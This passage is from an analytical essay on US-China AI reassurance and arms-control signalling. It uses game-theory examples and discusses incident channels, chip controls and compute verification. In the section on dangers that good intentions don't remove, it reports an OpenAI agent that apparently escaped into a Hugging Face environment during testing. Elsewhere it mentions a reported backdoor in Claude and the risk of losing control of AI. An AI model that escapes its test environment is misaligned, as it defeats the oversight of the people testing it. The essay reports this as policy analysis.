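Bessent described the American plans more fully on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech, he said the United States wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple" from China, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

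Sharing test methods would be a small sacrifice for either type of state. An expansionist could offer methods that are already public and learn from those that other states share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reportedly discussed "minimum guardrails" for AI and keeping humans involved in military decisions that use it. A rule requiring human involvement could put an aggressor at a disadvantage, because waiting for a human may mean losing a fast-moving battle. But a rival would probably not notice if the aggressor broke the rule.

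It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry for a date, and the spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have done some of the work there, but a leaders' meeting is a poor substitute for specialists working through a technical agenda.

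### Chips as a signal

A concession on chips would reveal much more than any of these steps. If the United States wanted a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals without serious risk, it would lose a great deal by letting China buy the most advanced AI chips. It would lose less if it wanted only security, but the risk would be irreversible because it can't recall chips it has sold.

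Washington could reduce the risk of chip sales by allowing limited sales first, much as states in Kydd's model begin by risking only part of what is at stake. But American companies profit from selling chips, so a government with bad intentions might approve small sales for the money. Sales large enough to be convincing might also be too dangerous for a well-intentioned government to approve.

Neither side has tested this so far. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that officials kept export controls out of the September talks on AI. Washington reportedly imposed new chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen meeting.

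Those restrictions need not mean that the United States is expansionist, since a fearful security seeker might impose them too. They should worry Beijing less if it already thought that any American government would tighten the controls, because it then learned little when this one did. Chinese commentators were predicting tighter controls in July, and Asia Times reported a consensus among them that the controls would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The restrictions may therefore have done more to speed up the development of China's own chip industry than to change Beijing's view of American motives.

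### Preventing accidents without trust

The agreements of 2024 and 2026 reveal little about motives, but they could still prevent a war that neither side wants. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications, are meant to keep rivals from misreading each other. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis and used through decades of hostility.

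Such measures need little trust. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI accident will start a fight that reduces each side's payoff by 50, and that an incident channel would halve that chance. The channel then raises each side's expected payoff by 0.5. An expansionist gains as much as a security seeker, as long as it wants to avoid fights it did not choose. The gain does not depend on the probability that the rival is honest, which is decisive in Kydd's game.

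AI may make these measures more urgent. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts may be less forgiving of a mistake, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, when an AI system makes it than when a human does. They may want to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. A government whose system caused such an accident would need to explain itself quickly.

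A state's claim that its AI malfunctioned is cheap talk, because a state that had attacked on purpose would say the same. A warning sent before the damage is visible is more credible than an excuse offered afterwards, because it lets the rival protect itself, which an attacker would not want. An incident channel will therefore work better if it has strict deadlines.

Some Chinese commentators want rules of this kind. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, argues that Washington and Beijing need to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they will share and what happens if one of them fails to report. The article also says they need to agree on what counts as a major risk, because they can't coordinate their responses if they define it differently.

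Warnings meant to slow a rival down are harder to believe. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two competing labs that each have private evidence about the dangers of AI and must decide whether to share it and whether to start an expensive safety project. Because a lab could gain by exaggerating the danger, its rival may treat even a compelling warning as a trick. The same suspicion could arise between governments. Beijing might believe an American report that a particular model had escaped, especially if it could see the effects, but still distrust American advice to delay China's next model.

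There is also a case against going further than accident prevention. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the possibility that AI will greatly increase a state's power. That possibility is a reason to be wary of limits that a rival might evade, but it is a weaker objection to an incident channel, which doesn't change either side's capabilities.

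The channel's usefulness will depend on details that neither government had made public by mid-November. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

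## Do the model's assumptions hold for AI?

An aggressor would give up little by taking the steps that Washington and Beijing have taken so far. Larger steps might reveal more, but Kydd had armies and missiles in mind when he explained how they work. His model assumes that successful deception brings only limited gains, that a state's motives do not change, and that its rival can see what it does. It also treats each state as a single actor and assumes that the two states' motives are the only source of danger. All of these assumptions are harder to justify for AI. The limit on gains from deception probably matters most, because without it an aggressor will copy any first step that an honest state would dare to take.

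### The prize for deception

In Kydd's two-round game, an expansionist reveals itself early only if waiting to cheat is not worth much more than cheating right away. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a case where waiting could be worth a great deal, in which the United States develops AI that outperforms people at most mental work and gains a decisive strategic advantage. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals beforehand that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. If it fails to convince them, a rival might start a preventive war while one is still possible.

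One obstacle has been called the "power shift problem". A signal sent today shows how the United States behaves under today's constraints, but its rivals need to know how it would behave once AI had removed most of those constraints. Signals may also become less costly over time, since a sum of money that would hurt a country now could be trivial once AI had multiplied its economy.

The worked example shows what this does to Kydd's mechanism. Suppose the expansionist's payoff from exploiting its rival in the second round rises from 5 to X, and nothing else changes. Defecting immediately still pays 1 + 4p*a* on average, while mimicking a security seeker now pays 1 + p(X − 1) − *a* + p*a*(4 − X). The expansionist won't mimic if

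*a* ≥ p(X − 1) / (1 + pX)

With trust at 0.4, a security seeker will risk at most 0.86 of the stakes in the first round.

| Payoff from later exploitation (X) | Smallest first round that deters mimicry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | The signal works |
| 10 | 0.72 | The signal works |
| 22 | 0.86 | The signal only just works |
| 50 | 0.93 | No signal works |

When trust is lower, a smaller prize is enough to break the mechanism. At a trust level of 0.2, no signal works once the prize, X, is above 7. These payoffs are invented, and nobody knows what a decisive advantage would be worth to a government that wanted to dominate others. But Kydd's mechanism can survive only a limited increase in the prize.

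Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion using formal models that do not draw on Kydd. The models adapt Fearon's work on resolve and Robert Powell's on shifting power. Patell and Guest apply them to the four types of costly signal that CSET took from Quek.

To use invented numbers again, suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war, and that domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 60, because peace would also let it dominate. An aggressive government would therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained one would accept. Installment costs also fail to distinguish the two governments, because the sender bears them however it uses its advantage.

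Tying hands and reducible costs do better because a government that keeps its word ends up losing nothing. If abusing the advantage triggered a penalty of 60, even an aggressive government would be better off keeping its promise. With a penalty that large, the government's motives would matter less, and its rival would not need to learn them from a signal like Kydd's.

A penalty that large is hard to find. Yoder pointed out that voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a distrusted rival, and Patell and Guest add that foreign governments may have no leverage over a state that no longer needs them. They think the state would still lose something by breaking its promise, because ruling by force could be less attractive than outgrowing everyone else, but they doubt the loss would be large enough.

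### Motives that change

States in Kydd's model keep the same type throughout the game, but a real government can get new leaders, or its current ones can change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They add that a rival may expect the change to be for the worse, since a government's ambitions could grow as domination comes within reach.

Even a small chance that a rival's intentions will change matters if betrayal would be disastrous. In the worked example, if a security seeker's payoff from being exploited is −8 instead of 0, the minimum trust threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A state certain of its rival's good intentions today would then still refuse to cooperate if it saw more than a 10% chance that those intentions would change before the decisive round. Few governments could promise a 90% chance that their successors will keep the same intentions.

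Patell and Guest derive a similar condition for preventive war. A rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of a change is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the limit is again 10%. Regular diplomacy can help by giving the rival fresh evidence of what the government's leaders want, but only the current ones. A penalty larger than the gain from domination would also restrain later leaders, unless they valued domination even more.

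### What a rival can see

In Kydd's model, each state sees the other's first move clearly, but a rival may not be able to tell whether a state is limiting its AI. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, looks at foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Computing power set aside for climate research can also simulate military plans, and a model that helps doctors with diagnoses can be adapted for the battlefield. Glaser's advice to reassure rivals by buying defensive weapons is hard to apply to technology so easy to convert. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the human control the two leaders endorsed in Shenzhen will work, and a software update might be enough to remove the human.

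Hickey considers computing power the most promising input to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job into policing declared data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could police declared sites because they could cut the power as a last resort. New chips can also be traced because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML builds.

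Hidden chips are much harder to detect. Satellites can reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. A government could therefore open its largest data centres to inspectors and train models elsewhere.

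Tools that check what a chip is doing are less advanced. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about another four years to spread widely enough. Software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power use with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to hide the training.

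Some simpler checks are closer to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate chips by timing their replies to trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but it does not show what the chip is computing. Shih, Song and colleagues, a team that includes Chinese and Western researchers, conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that practical arrangements still need more research and testing.

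Governments may respond by limiting only what they can easily check. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive verification, according to an article in War on the Rocks. An AI agreement might likewise cover only the largest data centres, and an expansionist would then willingly sign it and use smaller ones.

Verification can help even if it reveals nothing about motives. If early detection limited the damage from betrayal, so that the payoff from being exploited was −2 instead of −8, the minimum trust threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on this approach in a draft agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. The agreement would be led by the United States and China, and verification is central to it because the parties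 lack trust.

### Misread actions

A rival can also see an action and misunderstand it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study states that take turns to act and sometimes mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. Suppose each state initially believes there is a 20% chance that the other is aggressive, misreads 5% of peaceful acts, and won't cooperate with a rival it thinks is probably aggressive.

Suppose the first state acts peacefully and the second misreads this as hostility. The second state's suspicion jumps from 20% to 83%, so it responds with hostility. The first state does not know about the mistake, and although it allows for the possibility, its suspicion still rises to 72% and it turns hostile too. Each then sees the hostility it expected, and two peaceful states can stay in conflict permanently.

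Making misreadings rarer does not solve the problem, because a rare mistake is more convincing when it happens. If states misread only 1% of peaceful acts, a single misreading raises suspicion from 20% to 96%. What helps is for both sides to know about the mistake. The first state can then excuse the hostile response and keep acting peacefully until its rival sees that it is doing so. An inspection system that gives both governments the same data could therefore do more good than better spying by each. (The model may be too gloomy, since its states care only about the current round. Leaders who valued future peace might risk a conciliatory gesture.)

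Acemoglu and Wolitzky suspect that misreadings are more common when actions are hard to observe, as in cyber operations. AI accidents could easily cause such misreadings. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) warns that a rival could mistake an AI system's false alarm or unintended cyber action for a deliberate attack, and might have little time to find out the truth.

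### Companies as senders

In Kydd's model, states decide for themselves whether to cooperate, but companies build most of the leading AI systems. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. If Beijing thinks these companies are independent, their request is weak evidence of what Washington wants. If it thinks Washington controls them, the request could look like an official attempt to slow China down.

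Rivals may assume that AI companies' ties to their government are closer than they are. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts had some reason to worry, because a government can buy what a company develops. The Pentagon has since awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

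Disputes about companies are already affecting relations between the governments. Xiao recounts that after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, people in Washington debated whether Chinese firms had copied the abilities of American models, and Bessent suggested sanctions. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

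A government could therefore take a real risk to reassure its rival, and one of its companies could then undo the effect. The government could reduce this danger by binding its companies by law, so that their restraint also reflects its own choices. But it would need to know what to require of them. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers know the most about AI's risks while governments have the power to act.

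### Dangers that good intentions don't remove

Two security seekers in Kydd's model could cooperate and both be safe if they were sure of each other's motives. With AI, they might still suffer a serious accident or lose control of a system. Xiao gives the example of an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into a Hugging Face environment during testing. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Nobody had intended the escape, so a better understanding of American motives would not have prevented it.

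The risk of losing control of AI also makes a pause for safety reasons weak evidence of good intentions, because an expansionist government that feared its own AI might slow down as readily as a peaceful one. Gorbachev's withdrawal from Eastern Europe was similarly ambiguous because the Soviet economy was failing.

But fear of AI can also make reassurance easier by reducing the prize for deception. Suppose an expansionist thinks it has only a 40% chance of keeping control of the AI that would give it a decisive advantage, and expects to gain nothing if it loses control. A prize of 22 is then worth 8.8 on average. With trust at 0.4, the smallest first round that deters mimicry falls from 0.86 to 0.69. Evidence that powerful AI is hard to control could therefore help two honest states identify each other, provided expansionists believed it too.

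### Why reassurance might still work

Patell and Guest do not think AI makes reassurance hopeless. Reassurance is hardest when everyone is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, but real rivals would probably be less sure. They might doubt that such an advantage is possible, because even a very advanced country might be unable to protect itself from retaliation. They might also doubt that the United States will gain one, or that it would want to use it against them.

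If a rival puts each of these three chances at 50%, it sees a 12.5% chance of being dominated. That is above the 10% threshold at which it would start a preventive war if domination were ten times as bad as the war. Lowering only its estimate of American aggression, from 50% to 30%, would reduce its estimated chance of being dominated to 7.5%.

An expansionist state that is unsure of the prize also has less reason to mimic an honest one. If it believes it has a 20% chance of winning 50 later and will otherwise get 5, its expected payoff is 14. With trust at 0.4, a first round worth 79% of the stakes would deter it from mimicking, and an honest state would still accept the risk of cooperating in that round.

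This supports the case for partial reassurance. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws a similar lesson from nuclear arms control, that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. However, preventing a war is a modest goal, because a rival that no longer wants to attack may still distrust the United States too much to limit its own AI.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that would be too weak alone. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert action, and end the waivers that let the Pentagon tell only a few members of Congress about the most secret weapons programmes. These changes would make betrayal slower and more embarrassing. But they could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that powerful AI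 weapons were coming, and a president with an overwhelming advantage might ignore them.

Escrow could create a more concrete penalty for breaking a promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Chips may work better than money, which could matter less in an economy transformed by AI. But the chips would have to be worth more than what an aggressor could gain by breaking its word, and the aggressor might try to take them back by force. If the host would destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival, the aggressor would have to strike the host and the rival at once.

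States could also build the commitment into hardware. For example, weapons could disable themselves if they entered a rival's territory. Such a weapon should be easier to design than one that won't strike first, because it only has to detect its location, not determine who started the war. The rival would still need to know that nobody had removed the limits or secretly built other weapons without them. Chips that prevent AI systems from having certain dangerous capabilities might take several years to develop. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such deep constraints today, and say it would first have to see much more value in demonstrating restraint.
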